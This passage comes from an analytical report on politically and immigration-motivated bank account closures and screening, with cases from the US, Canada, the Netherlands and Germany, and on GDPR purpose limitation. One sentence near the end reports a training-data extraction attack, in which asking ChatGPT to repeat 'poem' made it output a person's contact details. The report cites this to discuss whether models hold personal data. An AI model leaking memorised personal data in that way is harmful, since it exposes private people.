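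In 2024, the House Judiciary Committee, under a Republican majority, said this material suggested searching payment messages for "Trump" and "MAGA", and using merchant category codes to find people who had bought guns or sporting goods. Card networks use these four-digit codes to record what kind of business took a payment. The codes don't identify what the customer bought, so a search for sporting-goods shops finds people who bought tents.

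The political search terms were even less precise. About 74 million people voted for Trump in 2020, and roughly 2,000 people entered the Capitol. If 1% of those voters had typed "Trump" or "MAGA" into a payment message that winter, the search would have returned 740,000 people. Even if all 2,000 intruders were among them, only about one match in 370 would have been an intruder. Investigators could have narrowed the results by date and place, but the search would still have selected customers for supporting the president.

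The committee also described Bank of America giving the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area around 6 January. That search was narrower, though it would still have caught hotel guests and journalists. A customer, Neil Castellon, has since sued the bank. *Bank of America Accused of Conducting 'Breathtaking' Surveillance on Customers* (Emem, 2026) reports the claim that the bank mined customers' data and unlawfully shared the results. NLPC, a conservative watchdog group, calls the bank "an unappointed arm of federal law enforcement" and says in *Bank of America Faces J6-Related Class Action* that Castellon was not the target of a criminal investigation. The lawsuit's claims are still allegations.

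If the committee described the documents correctly, officials proposed changing both the list of search terms and the data to be searched. Only software could run such searches across millions of payments. But the proposal does not prove that banks ran the searches, and the people found did not necessarily lose their accounts. The slogan "MAGA" also appeared on WePay's list. WePay might have taken the term from the government's material, but nothing reported about the company shows this, and the two could easily have chosen it independently.

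The strongest defence of the search is that it responded to an actual attack, and that police routinely ask banks for help finding suspects. The case against it is that, instead of relying on a slogan, officials could have given banks suspects' names or asked a court for records from particular places and times.

### The campaign against "antifa" funding

Antifa, short for anti-fascist, is a loose movement of left-wing activists, some of whom have used violence at protests. In September 2025, Trump signed an order calling it a "domestic terrorist organization". Three days later he issued NSPM-7, a memorandum on political violence. He had signed an order against political debanking less than two months earlier.

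Salon (2025) quotes a passage from NSPM-7 that lists "common threads" in violent conduct, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. Trump directed counterterrorism investigators to act against groups in these categories. Officials told The Japan Times (2025) that the Treasury and the tax authority would also act against left-wing groups that the administration accused of funding and organising violence.

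The government's reason is prevention, and Katie Couric Media's *Inside the Little-Known Tool the Trump Administration Is Using* describes a strategy of disrupting groups before they act, which includes investigating their funders. In December 2025 Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, ordered a review of five years of agency files on antifa. Investigating political violence is legitimate, and money can lead investigators to its organisers. But several of the "common threads" are opinions, and most people who hold them have never attacked anyone.

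It is harder to establish what banks had to do. NSPM-7 directed the Treasury to give banks guidance on filing suspicious activity reports about this kind of funding. FinCEN's public list of key terms, last updated in July 2026, includes student-aid fraud, fuel smuggling and human trafficking at the World Cup, but nothing on antifa or domestic political violence. FinCEN also issues non-public advisories, so it may have given banks no such instruction or given one confidentially, and an outsider can't tell which.

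One public change to the screening lists came in November 2025, when the State Department added four European groups that it called "Antifa-linked" to its list of foreign terrorist organisations (Vandergriff, 2025, *Foreign Terrorist Designations Pose Civil Liberties Concerns*). Such a listing triggers sweeping financial sanctions (Just Security, *How Designating Antifa as a Foreign Terrorist Organization Could Threaten Civil Liberties*). US banks therefore had to screen for these groups, which most banks do with software.

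One of the four is a German group called Antifa Ost. Suppose a lawful club called "Antifa Oslo" has an account at a US bank. Two edits turn one name into the other, and the longer name has 11 characters, so the simple formula gives

100 × (1 − 2/11) ≈ 82.

The club triggers an alert at a threshold of 80. An analyst should clear it within minutes, but might hesitate because of what the president has said about the movement. Vandergriff worries more broadly that the foreign listings give investigators the foreign connection they need to use stronger surveillance powers against critics at home.

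The domestic designation has much less legal force. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that no statute lets a president designate domestic groups, that antifa is not an organisation, and that the designation has no legal effect. It also objects that the order treats "material support", the crime of helping terrorists, too broadly. Prosecutors in a domestic case must show support for one of a defined set of terrorism crimes, but Trump told officials to investigate support for "any and all illegal operations". The Center fears this could reach somebody who hands out water at a protest.

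A bank may react to the designation anyway. A person quoted in Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin's Mostly Unnoticed Move to Crack Down on the Opposition* called it "a legal nullity in many respects" but added that "financial institutions don't care about that". The closure rule may explain this, since a small nonprofit earns a bank very little and a federal investigation could cost it a great deal.

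In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the administration was not retreating from its crackdown on "antifa". Sanneh (2026, *Bessent doubles down on 'antifa' crackdown, with stakes for banks*) expected the crackdown to make politically sensitive nonprofits riskier customers for banks. On 1 December Yousef (2026, *How the Trump administration is using a post-9/11 counterterrorism tool at home*) reported growing evidence that the government was using counterterrorism methods inside the country. ICNL, a centre for nonprofit law, notes that the government has not designated any US-based nonprofit as a foreign terrorist organisation.

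There is good public evidence of what officials intended but little of what banks did to particular nonprofits. A bank that dropped a nonprofit for its anti-capitalist opinions would seem to defy the debanking order, but it would have a defence if it recorded a risk of terrorist financing as the reason. The Treasury's campaign makes that reason much easier to record.

### Account closures linked to immigration policy

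*As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, June 2026) reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts believed banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies.

The article's chart appears to use complaints to the CFPB, so the figure is probably a count of complaints. If so, it is high. The Senate Banking Committee counted 8,056 complaints about closed deposit accounts over three years, or about 2,700 a year. Adding 3,899 complaints from people who could not open an account brings the average to about 4,000 a year.

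Some of the increase may have nothing to do with banks. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed the rise on abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). But those firms mostly dispute credit reports, and even a doubling of closure complaints would leave them well short of 20,000 in a few months. A complaint also can't establish why the bank closed the account, which is a larger weakness in this evidence.

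The obvious next step would be to search the complaints for "passport" or "visa", as Reuters did for political and religious words in 2025. But in August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing people's written descriptions of their complaints because they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). That is a fair criticism, though withholding the descriptions also removes one of the few ways for outsiders to check.

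The order of events also matters, so the table combines the date of FinCEN's first alert with the dates in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14406*, a record of federal measures.

| Date | Document | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2025 | FinCEN alert to money-transfer firms | Reports on suspicious transfers abroad involving people without legal status |
| 19 May 2026 | Executive Order 14406 | An advisory to banks and proposals for tighter customer checks |
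| 5 June 2026 | Joint advisory from FinCEN and bank regulators | Reports on unlawful employment, with 18 red flags |
| 8 June 2026 | CFPB statement to lenders | Attention to immigration status when judging whether a borrower can repay |
| 13 July 2026 | Guidance on lending from three bank regulators | Attention to the credit risk of borrowers without permission to work |
| 17 November 2026 | FinCEN's proposed rule | Power for banks to ask about the immigration status of business owners |

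Berry's article appeared on 24 June, 19 days after the joint advisory and 36 days after the executive order, so neither is likely to have caused most of the closures "in recent months". The November alert came early enough to have caused them, but it was addressed to money-transfer firms.

Banks may have acted in anticipation of citizenship checks. Axios' *Trump considers citizenship checks for bank accounts* (2026) reported in February that the idea was under consideration, and noted that about half the population has no passport. Other closures had older causes. In January, CiberCuba attributed the closure of Cuban customers' accounts to sanctions on Cuba as well as to immigration policy. In 2018, Bank of America rejected one customer's immigration papers and froze his money, leaving him unable to pay his rent. The bank said it asks about citizenship to comply with sanctions on particular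 countries, as quoted in Truthdig's *Bank of America Freezing Accounts of Suspected Non-Citizens, Report Finds*.

### What banks were told to look for

FinCEN's November 2025 alert covered transfers of money "derived from unlawful employment", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FinCEN Urges Money Services to Be Extra Vigilant in Cross-Border Remittances*. Ordinary wages could therefore count as suspicious if a worker without a work permit sent part of them home. Analysts quoted in *FinCEN Targets Undocumented Migrants in Latest Advisory* thought this appeared to contradict earlier guidance and could expose migrants to detention. FinCEN had already required some money-transfer firms near the Mexican border to keep extra records, though court orders had exempted firms in parts of California and Texas (FinCEN, 2025).

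The joint advisory of June 2026 (FinCEN, 2026) is the most detailed of these documents. It describes a real fraud in which employers hide unauthorised workers by paying them through shell companies, often in cash and without payroll tax. In one case, two people cashed about $89 million in cheques for construction firms and cost the government more than $38 million, and one received a 17-year sentence. Banks reported over $2.5 billion in suspicious activity of this type in 2025, though not all of it has been proven criminal.

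Several red flags fit these schemes well, such as a company with a large turnover that pays hardly any payroll tax. Others describe ordinary workers. One is a customer who receives regular app payments from a small, new company in farming, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing, which could be a waiter at a recently opened restaurant. Seventeen of the 18 flags apply only to those five industries, in which many immigrants work.

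FinCEN also drew attention to the Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authority issues to foreigners who cannot get a Social Security number. Some holders are in the country lawfully, and others live abroad. FinCEN encouraged banks to consider whether a customer's use of an ITIN to open an account or borrow money "may be a relevant risk factor". Another red flag combines an ITIN with work in one of the five industries and an account used for little except sending money abroad, a description that would also fit a cleaner supporting her parents.

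FinCEN sensibly cautioned that no single red flag proves anything, that no type of customer carries a uniform level of risk, and that the flags create no new legal duties. An analyst can follow that advice, but transaction monitoring raises an alert on whatever pattern a bank has programmed. If a bank counts an ITIN as a risk factor in its scorecard, every customer who has one starts with a worse score.

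The cost of the extra checks could lead banks to close accounts even without an alert. If a bank felt obliged to investigate every ITIN holder, and each investigation cost more than an honest customer brought in, it would lose money on all of them. Regulators did not order these checks for everyone. But Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*, found that banks, especially smaller ones, were still unsure what examiners would expect, though relieved that they did not have to verify citizenship.

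Two days before the advisory, Latin Times' *Trump Moves to Restrict Financial Access for Undocumented Migrants* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying that accounts "being used to enable Illegal Immigration" would "be shut down". His executive order does not tell banks to close any accounts, but a cautious compliance officer guessing what the government will punish may give the remark more weight than the order.

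### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

Trump gave two reasons in the order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026): weak identity checks help cartels and traffickers, and lending to people who may be deported is risky because they could lose their wages. The first reason rests partly on an analysis of Chinese money-laundering networks, which used foreign passport holders' accounts to move over $312 billion. That is a serious problem, but it is little evidence about the risk posed by a farm worker with a tax number and a savings account. The second reason is stronger as an argument about lending, since a deported borrower may well stop paying. But it can't justify closing the current account of a customer with no loan or overdraft, who owes the bank nothing.

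In *The Trump Admin Wants Western Union and MoneyGram To Report on Immigrants* (2025), the libertarian magazine Reason accused the administration of turning FinCEN against people who wanted to send money home. The Cato Institute (2026) criticized the July lending guidance under the heading "Choke Point, Again". *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns*, from Compliance Alliance, which advises banks, describes a fear that banks would become "immigration-adjacent screeners". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a legal advocacy group, tried to limit the effect of the CFPB's statement by insisting that it created no new duty. In NCLC's *New CFPB Advisory Telling Banks To Consider Immigration Status*, one of its lawyers said lenders had no need to question existing credit card holders "with foreign sounding names".

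Cato's comparison with Choke Point is apt in one respect, because in both cases officials relied on banks' fear of them instead of a rule that a court could review. But the payroll schemes are crimes that FinCEN had warned about in a 2023 notice on the construction industry. The sequence therefore looks more like Koops's function creep than a sudden change of purpose. FinCEN first asked about payroll fraud by builders, then about migrants' transfers, then about tax numbers in five industries. Unlike in Koops's definition, each step was public, and people disputed it.

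The debanking order gave these customers little protection because it covers politics and religion, not immigration status. Insurance Journal quoted one defence of the order: "access to the financial system is a fundamental right for all Americans". The administration can reply that people without legal status are not Americans, but citizens with a mismatched Social Security record or a new employer in construction can also match the red flags. The OCC co-signed the advisory four months before it published its criticism of banks for turning away unpopular customers.

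### Who changed which setting

In published documents, the regulators changed the list of patterns that banks should look for, gave a new meaning to ITINs, which banks already held, and introduced the key term "FINANCIALINTEGRITY-2026-A002" to label the resulting reports. Each bank then decided whether to change its software, and those decisions are not public. Neither the timing nor the complaints show that an automated alert caused any of the 20,000 closures. Staff could have closed accounts simply because a customer's visa had expired.

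Errors may now spread more easily between banks. On 12 June the Treasury widened the rules on sharing customer data. *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (ABC News, 2026) linked the change to immigration enforcement. The law firm Willkie (2026) says the guidance presents sharing as a way to stop fraud and lets banks exchange camera footage, internet addresses and warning signs such as several accounts with similar details. This should help to catch fraudsters who move from bank to bank. But if one bank wrongly flags a customer and others act on its warning, she can no longer count on another bank to judge her case independently.

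The proposed rule of 17 November would go further than any of the earlier notices because it would change binding regulations. Banks could ask about the immigration status and work permits of the people who own a business customer, when other signs of risk justified it, and could not rely on an ITIN alone to identify those owners. The rule would not cover ordinary personal accounts. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. If FinCEN adopts the rule, some banks will record immigration status in their customer files, and any model that later reads those files could use it for another purpose.

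## Other countries: protest freezes, fraud registers and foreign sanctions

The American requests left each bank to decide how far to go. In February 2022 the Canadian government instead gave its banks an order, which judges have since examined closely. Official records are also unusually full for a Dutch model that scored benefit claims and for a German bank that reacted to an American terrorist list.

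### Canada's emergency freezes

For about three weeks in January and February 2022, protesters filled the centre of Ottawa, many of them demonstrating against COVID-19 restrictions. Many came in large trucks, which blocked the streets around Parliament. Trucks also jammed border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since it replaced the War Measures Act in 1988 (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

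Government regulations made it a crime to join an assembly likely to lead to a breach of the peace, and banned support for participants. A separate economic order required banks to freeze the accounts of people who broke these rules and to report them to the national police.

This changed what banks had to screen for. A sanctions list gives names, often with dates of birth, but the order only described the people it covered. It applied to any "designated person", and banks had to disclose property that they had "reason to believe" such a person owned, held or controlled. A bank can't tell from its records who parked a truck outside Parliament, so it has to get names from somebody else or guess from payments. A card payment for diesel in Ottawa could come from a protester or a delivery driver.

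Names alone would not have been enough to identify the right people. If a bank with several million customers received 100 names without dates of birth, and each name matched 20 customers on average, it would find 2,000 people, of whom at most 100 would be the right ones. The Canadian order required disclosure without a warrant and set out no specific procedures.

An official commission concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the very high legal standard for using the Act. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024. Justice Richard Mosley found that there had been no national emergency, that freezing the accounts was a seizure, and that making banks pass customers' details to the police was an unreasonable search. According to JURIST's *Canada dispatch* (2024), he also found that the regulations infringed the free expression of peaceful protesters.

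On 16 January 2026, three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling. In its own summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal accepts that the economic order had a pressing and substantial objective. But it calls the way the government carried out the order "ad hoc and fraught with confusion", and finds that it intruded on privacy more than necessary. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) describes this finding as separate from the one about the emergency. A government with a real emergency might therefore still need a better procedure for searching bank records.

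The Canadian government maintains that its measures were targeted, proportional and limited in time. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* points out that common-law courts have usually deferred to governments on such questions, so the Canadian rulings are unusual. They may also be overturned, because the Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups.

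The rulings do not show that software chose any of the customers. The rest of the case is clear because the government used a public order to change both the list and what happened to customers who matched it. But even the first judgment came almost two years after the freezes, too late to help a customer who could not pay her rent that month.

### How the Dutch model scored parents

The Dutch tax authority pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. Its benefits office pays an advance and checks the details later, which makes the scheme vulnerable to fraud. In what the Dutch call the "Bulgarian fraud", a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The case added to political pressure for stricter controls, which had been growing since 2011.

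From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a model to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims its staff should check by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from a finance minister to parliament, describes the model most fully. The model worked in four steps.

1. Staff gave it thousands of earlier claims that people had checked and marked correct or incorrect.
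2. The model compared the two groups on several dozen indicators, such as income, benefit debts, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. A value that was common among incorrect claims and rare among correct ones raised the risk score, and the reverse lowered it.
3. Each month, before the office paid out, the model gave every pending claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.
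4. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores. The number depended on how many people were free to do it.

An employee told investigators that the model sent the 100 highest-scoring claims to staff for checking. If it did so every month for childcare, staff checked about 1,200 claims a year in a programme covering more than half a million households. The office also said that in principle it checked every claim scoring above 0.8, so the number may have been different.

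One indicator in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the risk. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1, and the model added these points to those for the other indicators. The head of the benefits office said that this answer alone could not produce a high score.

The Dutch benefits office had a proper reason to hold applicants' nationality. A foreigner's right to childcare benefit depends on lawful residence, and nationality helps to determine which residence rules apply. But in its 2020 report on the use of nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It used nationality to predict mistakes, which is repurposing of data in the strict sense, even though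 the model as a whole was still used to find incorrect claims.

The ministry said it included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more errors. The second reason may well have been true, since the forms were hard to follow for people who read little Dutch. It would have justified offering help in other languages, which the office later did, but it is a much weaker reason for holding up the payments of everyone who lacked a Dutch passport.

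The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the indicator was discriminatory, and that it was unlawful because the office could have used less intrusive data. It also found that the office had broken the law by keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens without needing them, and by using nationality when looking for organised fraud. In two investigations, the office requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality after a tip about fraud, which required only a database query, not a learned model.

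DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the tax office treated dual nationality as a potential risk. The authority found, however, that the model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch.

### Did the model feed on its own results?

The office retrained the model on claims the model had selected for checking. Amnesty International argues in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that this produced a discriminatory loop, in which the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more and more often. The Dutch Banking Association warned banks about the same kind of loop.

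The ministry's letter suggests that the loop weakened this indicator instead of reinforcing it. The effect of nationality on the score shrank over the years as the model was trained on more correct claims from people who were not Dutch. In October 2018 nationality no longer helped to predict errors in childcare claims, and the office removed it. The office had also added randomly chosen claims to the training data, the standard remedy for such a loop. An applicant who passed a check also stayed in the scheme and became an example of a correct claim, unlike a customer whose account a bank has closed.

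The office kept no documentation of the model's training before March 2016, so nobody can check how much weight nationality carried in the first three years. The training labels were also unreliable. The office sometimes cut a parent's benefit because she hadn't sent a document, or because its own staff had failed to record one properly. If those parents' files went back to the model as incorrect claims, it learned to flag people who had trouble with paperwork.

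Removing the nationality indicator would not have removed the unequal treatment. A review of the 1,000 highest scores for childcare found that people who were not Dutch were overrepresented, as were single parents, city dwellers, families with incomes below €20,000 and parents using many hours of care. The ministry said that part of this reflected who receives the largest benefits, but admitted that it couldn't rule out bias and called the people concerned a vulnerable group.

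Staff reviewed each selected claim without seeing the score or the reasons for it, so they couldn't simply defer to the score. But selection itself harmed parents. New applicants waited between one month and several months for their money, and the rules were so strict that a small mistake could mean repaying a large sum. Amnesty objects mainly to the secrecy, because an official who doesn't know why the system selected a parent can't tell her why.

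A tip reached the data-protection authority in April 2017. In July the tax authority replied by letter that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that this had been wrong or incomplete. The data-protection authority lost almost two years by relying on the letter. It learned how the model worked after visiting the office, interviewing employees and demanding the scorecards.

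The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with complaints and objections. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model did not comply with European data law. The authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million over its use of nationality data.

### A fraud register without a clear purpose

The tax authority also kept a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility, from 4 November 2013 to 27 February 2020. Each entry, which officials called a signal, held a person's citizen number, some set fields, a large free-text box and sometimes an attached document. Signals came from the public, the police, local councils and the tax authority's own algorithms. By the end, the register held about 540,000 signals on more than 270,000 people and businesses, including hundreds of minors.

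*Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) found that the tax office had never specified what the register was for. Staff stored whatever seemed useful, including medical details, nationality and criminal records. Officials consulted the register when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims, criminal investigators looked people up in it, and debt collectors used it when deciding on fines. The tax office also shared entries with other public bodies and private parties.

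Koops would call this function creep, except that the register had no settled purpose to depart from, so officials could add uses without having to ask whether they were allowed.

Many of the entries were also wrong. Some people were listed as fraudsters without a proper investigation. When an investigation cleared somebody, staff often failed to record it, so the suspicion stayed. Some entries dated from 2000.

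The register stored the results of some fraud-detection algorithms, and staff consulted it when they built risk models, so one algorithm's guess could be recorded as a fact about a person in the data used to build another. A person wrongly flagged in this way would seem to have two independent signs of fraud against her when there was only one. The design allowed this, though the inquiry does not trace it happening to a particular taxpayer.

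A change of target would also have been hard to detect. The tax authority did not log who viewed, changed or exported an entry, and staff copied entries into spreadsheets that colleagues without permission could open. A privacy check in April 2018 found problems with the register's purpose, security and storage periods. In May 2019 the tax authority tried to restrict access, but only by changing the internal link to the application. It switched the register off almost two years after the privacy check, and only after journalists had asked questions.

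The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €3.7 million in April 2022, less than €14 for each person affected. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) covers six breaches, including the failure to define a purpose. The minister accepted all the findings. By then the tax authority had written to about 200,000 people on the register, and only about half of them had learned why they were on it. In some cases the tax authority itself did not know the reason.

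The data-protection authority later investigated another tax database, called RAM, and six similar systems, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie rapport AP RAM* (2025).

### An American list in German banks

The US State Department put "Antifa Ost" on its terrorist lists in November 2025, but Germany and the EU did not follow. Within weeks, two German banks gave notice that they would close the accounts of an association that was not on the US lists.

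The association, Rote Hilfe ("Red Aid"), has about 18,500 members and helps people on the left who face prosecution get legal advice and lawyers. It is legal, though German domestic intelligence has watched it since at least 2012. The journalist Monroy (2026) reports in *Red Aid once again fends off debanking after US sanctions* that it had repeatedly asked for donations for defendants in the "Antifa Ost" cases, some of whom are accused of attacking people at a far-right event in Budapest in 2023. He adds that no organisation called "Antifa Ost" exists in Germany.

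On 9 December 2025, the Göttingen savings bank wrote to Rote Hilfe that it would close the association's account in two months. Late that month GLS, a co-operative bank with social and environmental aims, also gave notice. None of the other banks Rote Hilfe tried would open an account for it. It risked being unable to pay staff, taxes and bills, or to collect its members' fees.

Name-matching software can't have made the connection by itself. "Rote Hilfe" and "Antifa Ost" both have ten characters, and changing one into the other takes nine edits, so the simple formula gives

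100 × (1 − 9/10) = 10.

No bank uses a threshold that low. The savings bank told the court that it had reassessed the customer after press reports, online references by the association and "Antifa Ost" to each other, and a question from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. An adverse-media search could have found the press reports and online references, but the judgment doesn't mention the bank using one.

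The bank's main fear was that the single correspondent bank through which it takes part in international payments would restrict or end the relationship over indirect links to a sanctioned group. It had checked the association's transactions monthly since 2015, but now checked them every working day, which it said took 30% of a full-time post. It also cited its reputation and a loss of trust.

The closure rule fits this case well. If a full-time post costs €60,000 a year, the checks cost €18,000 a year, probably far more than the bank earned from the account. But the bank created that cost itself when it raised the customer's risk rating and decided that the new rating required daily checks. If a bank may do this without giving evidence, it can make any customer too expensive to keep.

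The regional court in Göttingen saw the difficulty. In the Landgericht Göttingen's *Urteil 4 O 396/25* (2026), its judgment of 16 January, it ordered the bank to keep the account open until the main case was over, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for the chairman. Savings banks are public bodies in Germany, so they may not act arbitrarily and need an objective reason to end a contract. The judges rejected each of the bank's reasons:

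- Foreign sanctions on a group that is legal in Germany and the EU do not justify closing the account of another legal group that supports it by lawful means. Neither does the economic power of the country that imposed them.
- The bank had only described fears about its correspondent and had not shown that they were well founded.
- A higher risk rating has to rest on concrete and accurate facts that a court can check, and the bank had presented none.
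- Holding an account for a political group does not suggest that a savings bank shares its aims. Some of the press enquiries that the bank complained about may have come only after it closed the account.

German courts have not fully settled whether the burden of compliance justifies closing an account. A higher court in Düsseldorf decided in 2020 that stricter anti-money-laundering checks could be a good reason, because a savings bank should be free to decline the extra work and risk. The Göttingen judges were inclined to disagree, quoting a legal commentary's warning that any new rule that increased a bank's workload would otherwise become a ground for dropping customers. They didn't have to decide the point, because the bank had failed to support its risk rating.

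The bank appealed and lost in September 2026. On 8 October the Göttingen court also decided the main case against it, though the bank may appeal again. Rote Hilfe, the winning party, reports in its account of the September ruling, *OLG: Sparkasse Göttingen muss Konto der Roten Hilfe fortführen*, that the higher court also found too few facts to support the bank's suspicions.

These rulings rest on the special duties of public banks, which a private co-operative such as GLS does not have. GLS had also closed the accounts of the German Communist Party. A paper published by the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, mentions a report that GLS had asked Rote Hilfe about links to "Antifa Ost" beforehand. Thousands of people signed an open letter to GLS. *Unmut wegen Kontokündigung der GLS-Bank* (Wyputta, 2026) reports that a board member told a members' meeting in June that the closures were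 no masterpiece, though the meeting clearly backed the management. *Rote Hilfe gewinnt nach Kündigung ihres Bankkontos auch vor dem OLG*, a post on the activist blog breakdownthewalls (2026), credits protest with changing the bank's mind. A smaller group with less public support could not count on protest having the same effect.

Since 1996, the EU's Blocking Regulation has forbidden European companies to comply with certain sanctions imposed by other countries. But when the Left Party asked the German finance ministry about the closures, the ministry described itself as powerless against the dominance of the US financial system, according to *EU blocking regulation does not protect against politically motivated debanking* (2026). The regulation has little influence on a bank that relies on an American bank, or on one that fears American fines, for access to dollars.

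### How much a foreign listing can justify

On 11 June 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on a more direct case, in which the customer himself was on the American list. A Slovenian bank had refused him a basic payment account in 2022. He had never been convicted of the offence behind the listing, and neither the UN, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Bankdienstleistungen* (2026), a bank can't refuse a consumer a basic account solely because he is on a foreign sanctions list. Every consumer who lives lawfully in the EU has a right to a basic account, subject to the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. A bank may treat a foreign listing as one relevant factor, but it has to assess the individual customer. It may refuse him only if it concludes that it can't manage the risk with measures proportionate to its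 size and type of business.

A match with an American list may raise an alert in a European bank's screening software, but the bank may not let that alert trigger an automatic refusal. The court also noted that a basic account carries less risk because its owner can do little with it.

Under the ruling, a small bank with one correspondent could still argue that it has no proportionate way to manage the risk. Only consumers have the right to a basic account, so it would not have helped Rote Hilfe, which is an association. The Slovenian customer does not have his account yet, because the ruling only interprets EU law and a court in Slovenia must now apply it to his case.

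## Laws that limit screening data and models to a stated purpose

The rulings on Rote Hilfe and the Slovenian customer govern what a bank may do once it has linked somebody to a foreign list. Data-protection, AI and banking laws can apply earlier, because some of them limit what a bank may look for and which records it may search. We can test all of these laws on one invented case, in which a bank runs a matcher that compares its customers' names with the official sanctions lists. A manager uploads a second list, of 500 people who campaign lawfully against a pipeline, and the matcher starts flagging those who are customers. Nobody has changed the code or asked customers for new information.

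### The European rule on new purposes

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation must have a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose when it collects personal data, and may not later process the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. A customer who gives her name to open an account can expect the bank to use it to run the account and carry out legally required checks, but not for whatever purpose it later chooses.

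The word "incompatible" leaves room for some new uses. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation has to weigh its link to the old purpose, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could do to people, and any safeguards such as encryption. Nearly all of these factors count against the pipeline list. Finding campaigners is unrelated to finding sanctioned people, customers would not expect it, a match reveals a political opinion, and a flagged customer could lose her account even if the list were encrypted.

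Political opinions are also sensitive data, which organisations may process only on special grounds. One of those grounds is that the person has plainly made the information public. Most campaigners have done so, which weakens this second barrier.

The GDPR therefore forbids the upload, and it binds the bank directly. A data-protection authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rule, but it first has to find out about the breach. The bank carries out the compatibility test itself, and nobody outside the bank has a reason to ask for the test unless a customer complains or an employee leaks the list. The Dutch tax office kept its fraud register for more than six years without defining a purpose for it.

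In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier call the principle "rather toothless" and say they think it has largely failed in practice. One of their complaints is that a new use needs only to be compatible with the old one, so the rule weakens when organisations reprocess data over several stages. Function creep, as Koops describes it, works in the same way.

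An organisation can skip the compatibility test if the person consents, or if an EU or national law permits the new use to protect an aim such as national security, crime prevention or tax collection. That law must be necessary and proportionate. Reuse for research, statistics or public archives normally counts as compatible. When police forces investigate crimes, a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR.

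Whether the pipeline list is lawful therefore depends on who wants it. A manager who dislikes campaigners has no exception to rely on. If a parliament required banks to search for campaigners as a threat to public security, the bank could comply, and the dispute would be over whether the law was proportionate, as it was in Canada after the freezes. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier to reuse data there. The Act automatically treats detecting and preventing crime as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, as long as the processing is necessary. A British bank would still have to explain why it needed the names of people whom nobody suspected of a crime.

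### How a trained model escapes the rule

The GDPR protects personal data, and a trained model may not contain any. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier illustrate the problem with an imaginary hospital, where researchers record the voices of volunteer psychiatric patients and train a model to recognise conditions such as depression from speech. They remove everything that could identify the patients. An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on recordings of people who phone to ask for cover.

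While the hospital handles the recordings, the rule limits it to the medical purpose the patients agreed to. Once the model consists only of anonymous numbers, the GDPR no longer applies to it and the hospital can sell it. The GDPR applies again when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but it then protects the caller, whose data the insurer collected to assess her application. She has probably consented, because the insurer would otherwise turn her down. Neither the sale nor the insurer's use of the model requires anyone to check what the patients agreed to. A bank could sell a model for detecting money laundering to a letting agency in much the same way.

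A model avoids these limits only if it is anonymous, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has set a high threshold for anonymity. Roussos and Hajduk mention a case in which ChatGPT, asked to repeat the word "poem" indefinitely, produced somebody's contact details. If a bank's model can be made to reveal details about the bank's customers, it still contains personal data and the bank can't sell it freely.

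### Tying the model itself to a purpose

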